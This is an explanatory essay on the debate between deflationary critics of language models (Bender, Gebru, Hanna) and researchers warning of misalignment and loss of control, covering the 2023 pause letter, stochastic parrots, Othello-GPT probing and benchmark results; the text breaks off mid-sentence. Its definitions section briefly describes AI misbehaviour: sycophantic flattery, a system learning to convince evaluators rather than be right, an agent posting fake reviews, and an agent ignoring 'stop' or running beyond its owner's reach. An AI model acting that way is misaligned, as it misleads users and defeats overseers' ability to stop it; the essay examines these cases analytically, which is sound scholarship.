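# Deflationary views of language models and the priority of present harms over misalignment

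## The dispute and its terms

The deflationary view of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is that they reproduce patterns in text and lack understanding, beliefs or goals. Some people who hold this view conclude that the danger of AI systems escaping human control is negligible, and that regulation, research and public attention should go to the harm that AI companies and their products already cause. Other researchers, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think that the danger is real and that governments should prepare for it now.

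The two camps clashed publicly in the spring of 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped set up (Fortune, 2023), released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They raised the prospect of machine-made propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The drafters cited twelve works to support their opening claim that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks. One was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings together likely word sequences without reference to meaning.

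Three days later the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors on the paper rejected the letter on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute for AI ethics. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and asked for rules on the companies instead. (They dated the letter 28 March, but the Future of Life Institute's page gives 22 March. The institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the embargoed text had leaked early.) Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four experts in all had objected to the use of their work. Tegmark told Reuters, in remarks also published by the magazine Profit, that citing people meant only that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the letter.

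The dispute arose again on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which places "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed by that day, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bender replied on Twitter that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, including data theft and wasteful energy use.

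### From predicting words to taking actions

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. The strengths of the connections between units are numbers called weights. The network takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time.

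Developers set a language model's weights by training rather than by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, they run the network over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Suppose a passage begins "She put the kettle on the" and continues with "stove". The network assigns some probability *p* to "stove", and the training procedure computes a penalty, usually −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes this stage as using billions or trillions of examples and taking weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues text. If someone types in a question, the model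 may answer it or may produce four more questions, because some text, such as an exam paper, is a list of questions.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the procedure shifts the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more probable. In another method, the model attempts tasks that can be checked without a person judging each answer, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that a computer can test, and the procedure reinforces the attempts that pass. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer, and Bengio and colleagues credit this with large gains in mathematics, coding and science.

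The term "next-word predictor" accurately describes how a language model is pre-trained and how it produces all its later output, one word at a time. Part of the dispute is how much the term explains about a model after it has been trained on ratings and results.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can take many actions towards a task. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday and an entry in the calendar. The surrounding software passes the request to the model with a list of available tools. The model outputs a line of text in a fixed format that names a tool, such as web search, and gives the search terms. The software runs the search, appends the results to the text and calls the model again. The model may then output an instruction to open a timetable, and later one to write to the calendar. The loop ends when the model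 outputs a final answer or the software stops it.

An agent can use the same model that answers questions in a chat window, but some of the model's output takes effect, such as by making a payment or deleting a file, before anyone has read it. Bengio and colleagues argue that failures in agents can do more damage than the same failures in a chatbot because people have fewer chances to step in.

### Harms and risks

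Bender (2026) warns that discussions of artificial intelligence risk incoherence without working definitions, because people use the term to mean different things. People also use the names for AI's dangers in different ways, which causes some of the dispute.

A *present harm* is damage that AI systems, or the firms that build and deploy them, are already doing to people. The damage can come from how a company organises its labour, as in DAIR's example of a worker who filters a generative system's output for a living and develops post-traumatic stress. It can also come from what a system produces. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe a system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers.

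*Misalignment* is a trained system's tendency to behave in ways that lead to results its developers or users did not intend and would reject. One example is sycophancy, which is flattery or agreement at the expense of the truth. A chatbot might assure applicants that their weak cover letters are excellent because raters in training liked praise. A single slip in arithmetic would not count as misalignment, because the word refers to a tendency. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways in which training can produce misalignment. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often. The system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place;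 when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Neither case requires a view about what goes on inside the machine, but the usual vocabulary can suggest one. At one point Bengio and colleagues explain misaligned systems as systems that "have goals" in conflict with people's intentions, but their glossary mentions only a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with those intentions. Anyone who denies that language models have goals can dismiss misalignment in the first sense without looking at any behaviour, whereas only observation can settle whether a system is misaligned in the second. *Goal-directed behaviour* likewise means behaviour that keeps steering towards a result when circumstances change, whatever is happening inside the system. A satellite navigation device shows a modest form of it when it computes a new route after each wrong turn, and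 few people think the device wants to arrive.

Misalignment is also different from *misuse*, where a person directs the harm. If a fraudster has a chatbot write a message to trick pensioners out of their passwords, the system has done what its user asked. If a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to improve the shop's ratings and the agent posts fake reviews, which the shopkeeper never wanted, the system is misaligned. The remedies differ because identity checks and criminal law can be used against the fraudster, while the shopkeeper has no ill intent to deter. Misuse and misalignment can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that people should have less of it.

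*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If an agent deleting old emails carries on after its owner types "stop", but the owner can still stop it by shutting the laptop, control has held. If the agent is running on rented servers that the owner cannot find or switch off, control has failed, though the stakes are trivial. Researchers worry about larger scenarios, in which recovery would be impossible or extremely costly. According to Bengio and colleagues, these would require AI systems with the capabilities to undermine oversight, a propensity to use those capabilities in that way, and a deployment that gives them the access to do it. Experts disagree widely about how likely this combination is. Some consider it implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous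 behaviour in time.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild. AI might cause such a catastrophe through loss of control or through misuse, for instance in making biological weapons. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter also cited, described a less dramatic route. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports her objection that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to aggravate existential dangers such as climate change.

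These terms describe different aspects of a harm, so several can apply to the same event. "Present" refers to when the harm happens, "misalignment" and "misuse" to how it comes about, and "existential" to how bad it is.

### The argument in two steps

With the terms in place, the reasoning that leads from the deflationary view to a ranking of priorities can be set out in three lines:

1. Language models reproduce patterns in text and lack understanding, beliefs or goals.
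2. So the risk from misalignment, loss of control included, is negligible.
3. So present harms should come first.

The *first step* is the inference from line 1 to line 2, and the *second step* is from line 2 to line 3. Critics rarely state the argument this baldly, and many have further reasons for the conclusion, but the parts are easy to recognise. In her own reply to the pause letter, which Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* summarised, Bender wrote that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'" and that the risks had never been about "too powerful AI". The risks she named instead began with the concentration of power in too few hands.

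The first step raises two questions. One is in what sense language models lack understanding or goals, and how anyone could tell. The other, which may be harder, is whether line 2 follows from line 1. If loss of control requires a system that wants something, then the absence of wants rules it out, but if it requires only behaviour that keeps steering towards a bad result, line 1 could be true and line 2 false. Line 1 also describes the systems that exist at a given time, while warnings about extinction mostly concern later ones, which developers may build and train differently.

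For the second step, line 3 may not need line 2. A person could think misalignment dangerous and still put present harms first, because the victims are alive now and the damage is certain. Conversely, someone who agrees that misalignment is negligible might rank misuse above both. The two sets of concerns may also be less separate than a ranking implies, because a misaligned chatbot can hurt someone today.

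Saying that one concern should come *first* suggests that they compete for something, such as legislators' time, research money or press coverage, and whether they do is a factual question. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Each side took a position on it early. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the harms of existing systems and the dangers of future ones "are not mutually exclusive challenges". In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers called it crucial to address the harms that people around the world were already feeling. Bender was still unpersuaded in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings about their own products belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Her university's Tech Policy Lab reported the remark in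 *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

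## What it means to say a language model does not understand

The claim that language models lack understanding, beliefs or goals combines several claims, and its best-known defence is mostly about understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system that learns only by predicting text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on. Their paper came out more than two years before ChatGPT, and its main examples are Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2.

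### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller's argument depends on how they define *form* and *meaning*. *Form* is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language. They define it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, roughly what a speaker uses the expression to convey. To understand *e* is to recover *i* from it. If a dinner guest says "It's cold in here", the intent may be that someone should shut the window, and a host who shuts it has understood. The sentence also has a conventional meaning, that the temperature is low, which stays the same whoever says it. This meaning also connects language to the world, because anyone can check it against the state of the room. They argue that a model trained only on text can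 learn neither relation.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages over an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is brilliant at statistics but knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening long enough, O can predict how B will answer A, and may notice that certain words appear in similar contexts. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

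Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it turned out. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But B used to answer similar-looking messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. A useful answer requires connecting words with real sticks and a real bear, which O cannot do.

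The catapult example is at least as important to the argument as the bear example, which people tend to remember. O's reply about the catapult worked because A assumed that somebody meant something by it and did all the interpreting.

Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as a prompt, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist gives the advice, and printed the first five completions. In one, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times. Four completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They judged the sum to be beyond GPT-2 and "any pure LM".

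Bender and Koller also imagine a model that trains on all the code on GitHub written in the programming language Java, without ever seeing what a program outputs, and is then asked to run one. They meant the request to be plainly unfair. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. They accepted that a learner might get at Java's meaning that way if its developers had equipped it to recognise the tests, but they counted the tests as partial *grounding*, their word for a link between language and the world. This concession seems larger than they acknowledged. Ordinary text is also full of questions with their answers and instructions with their results, so whether a collection of internet text is "only form" becomes a matter of degree.

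Bender and Koller acknowledge a second limit to the argument. By "language model" they mean a system trained only to predict text, and they allow that other training signals could teach some aspects of meaning. Post-training supplies such signals through human ratings and checkable tasks, so the impossibility claim strictly covers only the base model. A defender could answer that a rater's approval gives a model far less connection to the world than a child has. Bender and Koller cite studies in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German, and in which infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings.

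Others reject the definition of meaning. According to *Stop saying LLM* (2025), Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that meaning comes from the role a concept plays among other concepts. On that account, much of the meaning of "aunt" lies in its connections with "sister", "mother" and "niece", and text contains many such connections. If they are right, the octopus understood more than its creators allowed, even though it couldn't have recognized a coconut.

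### Readers who supply the meaning

A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Gebru (2021), with Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and others, considered how people read machine-made text. When people talk, they keep track of what the other person believes, knows and is trying to do. They do the same when they read a letter from a stranger, forming a partial picture of the writer. Bender and Gebru argue that readers cannot help doing this with machine-made text too, so the coherence they find in it is their own contribution. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered a question about the leader of the Wagner mercenary group with a full military biography, including units and dates. The answer reads as if someone who knew the subject had written it, but in Bender and Gebru's view nobody was telling the reader anything.

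"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" illustrates one such danger with a translation error. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. The man had meant something by his post, but nothing in the translation showed readers that the meaning had changed.

Bender and Gebru make stronger claims about the models themselves than the octopus argument requires. They write that there is no communicative intent behind the text, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They support this by pointing out that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt the intent, but a weaker reason to deny a model of the world, since a network might form one because it helps with prediction. Their definition of a stochastic parrot also includes a claim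 about mechanism that experiments can test, which is that the model works by "haphazardly stitching together" sequences seen in training.

Bender and Koller had experimental support at the time. They recount that BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added reworded examples so that particular words no longer gave away the answer.

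Bender still holds this position. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a commentary that disputes it, quotes her and the sociologist Alex Hanna as writing in 2025 that models have "neither understanding nor communicative intent". The commentary replies that ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users cannot all be too credulous to tell competent language from parroting. This argument is weak, because people grew attached even to ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, and Bender and Gebru had already offered an explanation of why readers find meaning in machine-made text.

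### Four things the denial can mean

Someone who says that a language model "doesn't understand" may be denying any of four things:

- that it grasps what words mean;
- that it has beliefs, desires or consciousness;
- that it shows goal-directed behaviour;
- that it can ever perform well beyond some fairly low ceiling.

These denials are independent, though they are easy to confuse. A chess program does not know what a king is and presumably wants nothing, but it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and the best programs beat every human. The denials about meaning and beliefs are true of it, while the other two are false, at least within chess.

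Other cases separate understanding, desire and behaviour in different ways. A dog scratching at a door wants to go out but does not understand the words on the notice there. A patient who wakes during surgery under a muscle relaxant has beliefs and wishes but shows no behaviour. A mathematician who understands multiplication perfectly well cannot multiply two thirty-digit numbers in her head, because of a limit unrelated to her understanding.

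Bender and Koller partly anticipated this when they considered what would follow if models trained on text alone came to translate as accurately as models trained on matched translations. One response would be to admit that such models had learned meaning. Another, which they suggested, would be to conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. Their position therefore combines a claim about what understanding is, which no test score could refute, with testable forecasts about bears and arithmetic.

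### Evidence on meaning

The best-known evidence against the parrot account comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 grid and flip the opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the researchers supplied neither the rules nor any picture of the board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it had not memorised games, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game with one particular opening, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

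Li and colleagues then checked whether the network represented the board internally. They trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the layer where it did best, compared with roughly 26% on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped. The network's next prediction then shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to do the same. They showed that the network encodes squares as "mine" and "yours" rather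 than black and white, and that adding a single list of numbers to the activity at each layer was enough to flip a disc. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors with the edit and 2.72 without it.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to hearing someone call out legal moves and then discovering a grid of seeds laid out exactly like the board. The natural conclusion is that the caller has been keeping track of the game. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accepts the edits as proof that the internal board helps cause the predictions. The board is not the whole mechanism, however. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move on, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that late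 in the game, when few squares are empty, the network also relies on shortcuts.

Deflationists can reasonably reply that an Othello board follows entirely from the list of moves, and that a short program could compute it. Nothing outside the symbols is involved, and nothing in the network corresponds to a wooden disc or to a person who wants to win. Bender and Koller had already said that structure a system can recover from form does not count as meaning. The reply seems right on their definition, and the network was a toy that was not trained on sentences. But the result damages the 2021 account, because it shows that training on bare sequences can produce an internal model of the situation they describe, and that the network can use this model to choose its output.

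Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) examined the question in real language models in a preliminary report, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages to the models in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and designed the rules so that familiar word patterns would often lead to the wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, one of which writes out its reasoning before answering, and collected 50 outputs per rule from each.

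One set of tasks used rare letter pairs such as "qw". When the prompt described the pairs as the building blocks of a language and asked for a story in it, they made up a median of 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's text. When the prompt listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up 0.2%. The prompts also differed in other wording, but seeing the letters alone clearly does not explain the gap. Llama, the only base model in the group, showed no reliable difference.

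In a second set, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each verb in a story. When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to its neighbour, the paired verbs became less similar in every model.

The hardest tasks involved translating between two invented languages. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying it into the translation changes the meaning. Another required an answer that shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale where 1 is a match with the answer key, the median score for that task was 0.65 for Qwen with written-out reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally matched a key exactly.

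Zimmerman and colleagues claim little more than that some outputs make sense only if the system has represented the content of the instruction. They take this to rule out a "strong" parrot hypothesis, on which patterns close to the surface of the text explain everything. They do not claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding. They also concede that everything they observed is still pattern matching if any pattern counts, however abstract.

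A deflationist can accept all of this and reply that the tasks convert strings into other strings, which the octopus might have managed. But that reply gives up the claim that models haphazardly stitch together sequences they have seen, because they had almost certainly never seen the sequences that made up the correct answers. And if "pattern matching" includes working out a tense system from a description, calling a model a pattern matcher no longer helps anyone predict what it will be unable to do.

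### Evidence on beliefs and goals

These experiments provide no evidence for or against consciousness. When Nanda and colleagues write of changing the network's "belief state", they mean changing the numbers that encode the board. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes functional understanding from human-like understanding. Functional understanding is the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and Lin thinks current models have a good deal of it. Human-like understanding involves experience and a body. Lin thinks current models lack this, along with consciousness and any unified beliefs or intentions, because they have no body, do not keep learning after training and lack a stable inner state.

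The claim that language models lack beliefs, desires and consciousness is plausible, but it rests on conceptual analysis and contested views about what a mind requires, and nobody has yet tested it directly. What chatbots say in conversation is poor evidence against it, because developers train them to speak in the first person. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan describes such talk as role play.

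Goal-directed behaviour is easier to observe. Othello-GPT showed little or none. As Li and colleagues point out, they trained it to make legal moves, whereas DeepMind trained its game-playing system AlphaZero to win. A model that merely continues a passage also shows little or none, since it produces likely text and stops.

An AI agent is different because, as Lin notes, its loop can work as a decision-making controller even though every step is still next-word prediction. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and tries another fix until the test passes is steering towards a result in the relevant sense. What a predictor can do also depends on the tools it is connected to. On a set of genetics questions, a language model connected to databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Lin objects that people who say "just a next-word predictor"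 mistake a correct description of one component for a description of the whole system.

### The ceiling and the record

The claim that training only on form limits what a system can do has fared worst. Bender and Koller expected any system trained this way to fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they said it could not do single-digit addition. Six years later, AI systems do well on far harder tests.

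FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, compared with a best score of about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. The two scores come from different versions, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after a review found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. So many corrections make the early score hard to interpret, but they can hardly explain the whole rise.

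ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something closer to what the octopus could not do. It consists of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the best AI system scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that by September, Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

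The research organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

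Defenders of a ceiling can still argue that the systems in question are not pure language models in the sense of 2020, because their developers trained them on results and gave them tools. That is true, and it protects the original argument, but it also means that the argument sets no limit on the products people now use. Defenders can also argue that benchmarks mislead. BERT's collapse is a precedent, and Zimmerman and colleagues point out that models with excellent scores on standard tests struggled with the team's invented languages. But the models they tested were much older than Astra, and it is hard to attribute success in unfamiliar environments to the kind of giveaway words that helped BERT.

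In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) discuss a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that recreating human-like cognition by computation would require impossible resources. They reply that a process can be very different from human thought without being worse at the task. They argue that the parrot metaphor suited early models but no longer suits models that write out intermediate steps, find errors in them and try again, because such models gain information from their own output. They call this "simulated reasoning" and grant that it remains brittle and has no grounding in experience. They offer a philosophical argument and report no experiment, but they explain how the octopus argument could be sound and its forecasts still wrong.

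Kempt and Lavie also worry that people who think of a chatbot as a parrot may underestimate it, which would leave them more exposed to its risks and less inclined to demand regulation. If so, the metaphor works against the critics who coined it, because they want regulation. Some critics of extinction warnings have since argued their case on other grounds.

### Which denials remain defensible

Bender and Koller define meaning as a link to communicative intent and to things outside language. The claim that language models do not grasp meaning is still defensible under that definition. Anyone who relies on the claim has to state the definition, because in the everyday sense, a person who follows unfamiliar instructions has understood them, and the better models now understand in that sense. The claim that language models lack beliefs, desires and consciousness is also defensible, though more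 as a philosophical judgement than as a finding.

The claim that language models lack goal-directed behaviour is true of a model that completes a single passage, but not of one that works in a loop with tools. The claim that their abilities have a low general ceiling is no longer credible. Narrower limits may well exist, for example in work that depends on having a body or on knowing particular people for a long time, but a critic who proposes one needs to name the task and explain why further training would not help. The two denials that have held up best concern the link between words and the world and what, if anything, the system experiences, but neither can be used to predict what an AI agent will do once it has access to someone's files.

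## The case for putting present harms first

Between 2023 and 2025, critics gave seven reasons for putting present harms first. Most of these would hold even if language models understood every word they produced, and the critics rarely rely solely on claims about the nature of the models.

A few collaborators wrote the best-known texts. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wrote the DAIR statement against the pause letter. Bender and Hanna (DAIR's director of research) then wrote an opinion article for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which the magazine printed in February 2024 as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". In 2025 they published a book, *The AI Con*. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), about the beliefs they see behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI),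 a hypothetical system that could handle almost any intellectual task.

Others reached the same conclusion independently. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It ended by calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, as quoted in Price and Connelly's reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price and Connelly have both held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

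The harms these critics describe come from many kinds of software. Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through programs that manage workers. In their book they add apps that let schoolchildren "undress" classmates in photographs, and a system called the Gospel, which they say the Israeli army used to expand its list of bombing targets in Gaza.

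### No mind to go rogue

Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that models such as ChatGPT have "no understanding of what the text means, let alone the ability to reason". They compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows a stock answer when shaken. As in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the reader supplies the meaning. On this view, an all-powerful machine that goes rogue is a "fantasy", because such a system has no wishes to act on.

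This first step of the argument is the only one of the seven grounds that fails without the deflationary premise. It also includes a denial of ability, which has held up less well than the denial of understanding. The blog review *"The AI Con" Con* complains that the book describes AI as it was in 2020 and that its authors admit they don't use the technology. Someone who never uses a chatbot can still document whom it hurts, but is at a disadvantage in judging what it can do. Whether a system without a mind could still escape control is a separate dispute.

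### Fear as advertising

*The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, begins in late 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI destroying humanity. Bender and Hanna call such language "a ruse" that keeps the public in awe of a supposedly world-ending technology while its makers get rich. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said a company that warns its system might kill everyone is still telling people that the system is very powerful. She thinks "doomers" and "boosters" agree that AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome.

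In *The AGI Mythology*, researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, cite a description of the term "AGI" as central to the "marketing efforts" of companies such as OpenAI. The science writer John Horgan compares AI executives to mobsters selling protection from a threat they create themselves, most recently in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (2026), his report of a talk by Bender.

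At least one advertisement has promoted an AI product by portraying it as deadly. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, the religion scholar Russell Johnson describes a Super Bowl commercial in which the Alexa+ assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways before viewers learn what the commercial is for.

None of this depends on language models being mindless. A company could exaggerate the abilities of a system that does understand, and a true warning might impress investors as much as a false one. But the warnings are a con only if they are false or insincere, and a speaker's motive cannot show that they are false. Price and Connelly point out that others often attack the motives of people who bring unwelcome warnings, and that people following a well-designed safety procedure ignore these attacks unless they bear on the warning's credibility.

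When a chief executive warns of a danger that outsiders cannot check, his shares in the company are a reason to discount what he says. That reason does not apply to academics with no product to sell, and according to Religion News Service, Bender and Hanna concede that some signatories of the public warnings are sincere. Gebru suggests a different motive for the academics in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation with Torres, where she wonders whether scientists such as Bengio want "to feel super important". But if critics can attribute executives' warnings to greed and professors' warnings to vanity, they can find a discreditable motive for any warning, whether or not it is true.

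### Forecasts without evidence

The estimates in Schumer's forum ran from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say that such numbers come from "fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". The spread supports them, since experts who shared good data would not disagree so widely. On KQED, Bender called judging AI by what it will supposedly do one day "citations to the future". She said that nobody excuses a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon on the grounds that a later model will get 50.

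People can share this objection and still be hopeful about AI. In The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, the AI researchers Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and four colleagues expect existing forms of AI to help with climate change and pandemics. They call AI that outperforms people at every task "an even more speculative concept" than general AI.

Hanna and Bender also call much of the research that supports the forecasts "junk science". They cite a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and OpenAI's claim that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. They wrote that outsiders could not test OpenAI's claim because the company would not describe the data. The complaint was fair, though tests such as Zimmerman and colleagues' invented languages have since offered a partial solution.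 Such tests give better evidence of what models can do, but they do not yet provide evidence that models will cause a catastrophe.

This reason for putting present harms first does not require the deflationary view, since a person could be convinced that language models understand and still think every p(doom) estimate worthless. It depends on the state of the evidence, so critics who rely on it have to keep checking that evidence.

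Price and Connelly answer it with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home the few who are in danger. NASA's managers broke it in January 1986. Engineers at the supplier Thiokol warned that the seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets could fail in the cold, and NASA's managers objected. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, the launch went ahead, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

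Price and Connelly suggest that the acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the whole species is at most that of commercial aviation, which they estimate at one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside would then have to show that its probability is below that figure. Neither a lack of evidence for the danger nor a range of guesses from 0 to 90% shows this.

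Critics distrust this kind of reasoning, with some justification, because if the stakes can always grow to outweigh a small probability, no evidence could ever count against the conclusion. Gebru told Truthdig about a conversation more than ten years earlier with someone who had attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources. The investor Peter Thiel had told the audience to work on AI. The acquaintance explained that even if the chance of a hostile superintelligence was extremely small, preventing it mattered most because so many people might live in the future. Gebru found this argument ridiculous.

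Price and Connelly avoid the worst of this because they name a threshold and count mainly the eight billion people alive today. But nobody knows how to show that a new technology's risk is below 1 in 10 million. Their rule gives a good reason to keep investigating the danger, but a much weaker reason to prioritize it over harms that are certain.

### The ethics of the far future

In the DAIR statement, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors blame the attention to hypothetical dangers on "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Torres, a former longtermist, defines it as the view that the value of what people do now depends almost entirely on effects in the far future. Torres cites one estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the part of the universe that humanity might reach. If so, an action that raised the chance of that future by only one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would be worth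 10<sup>18</sup> lives in expectation, which is nearly 800 million times the number of people living in severe poverty today (about 1.3 billion).

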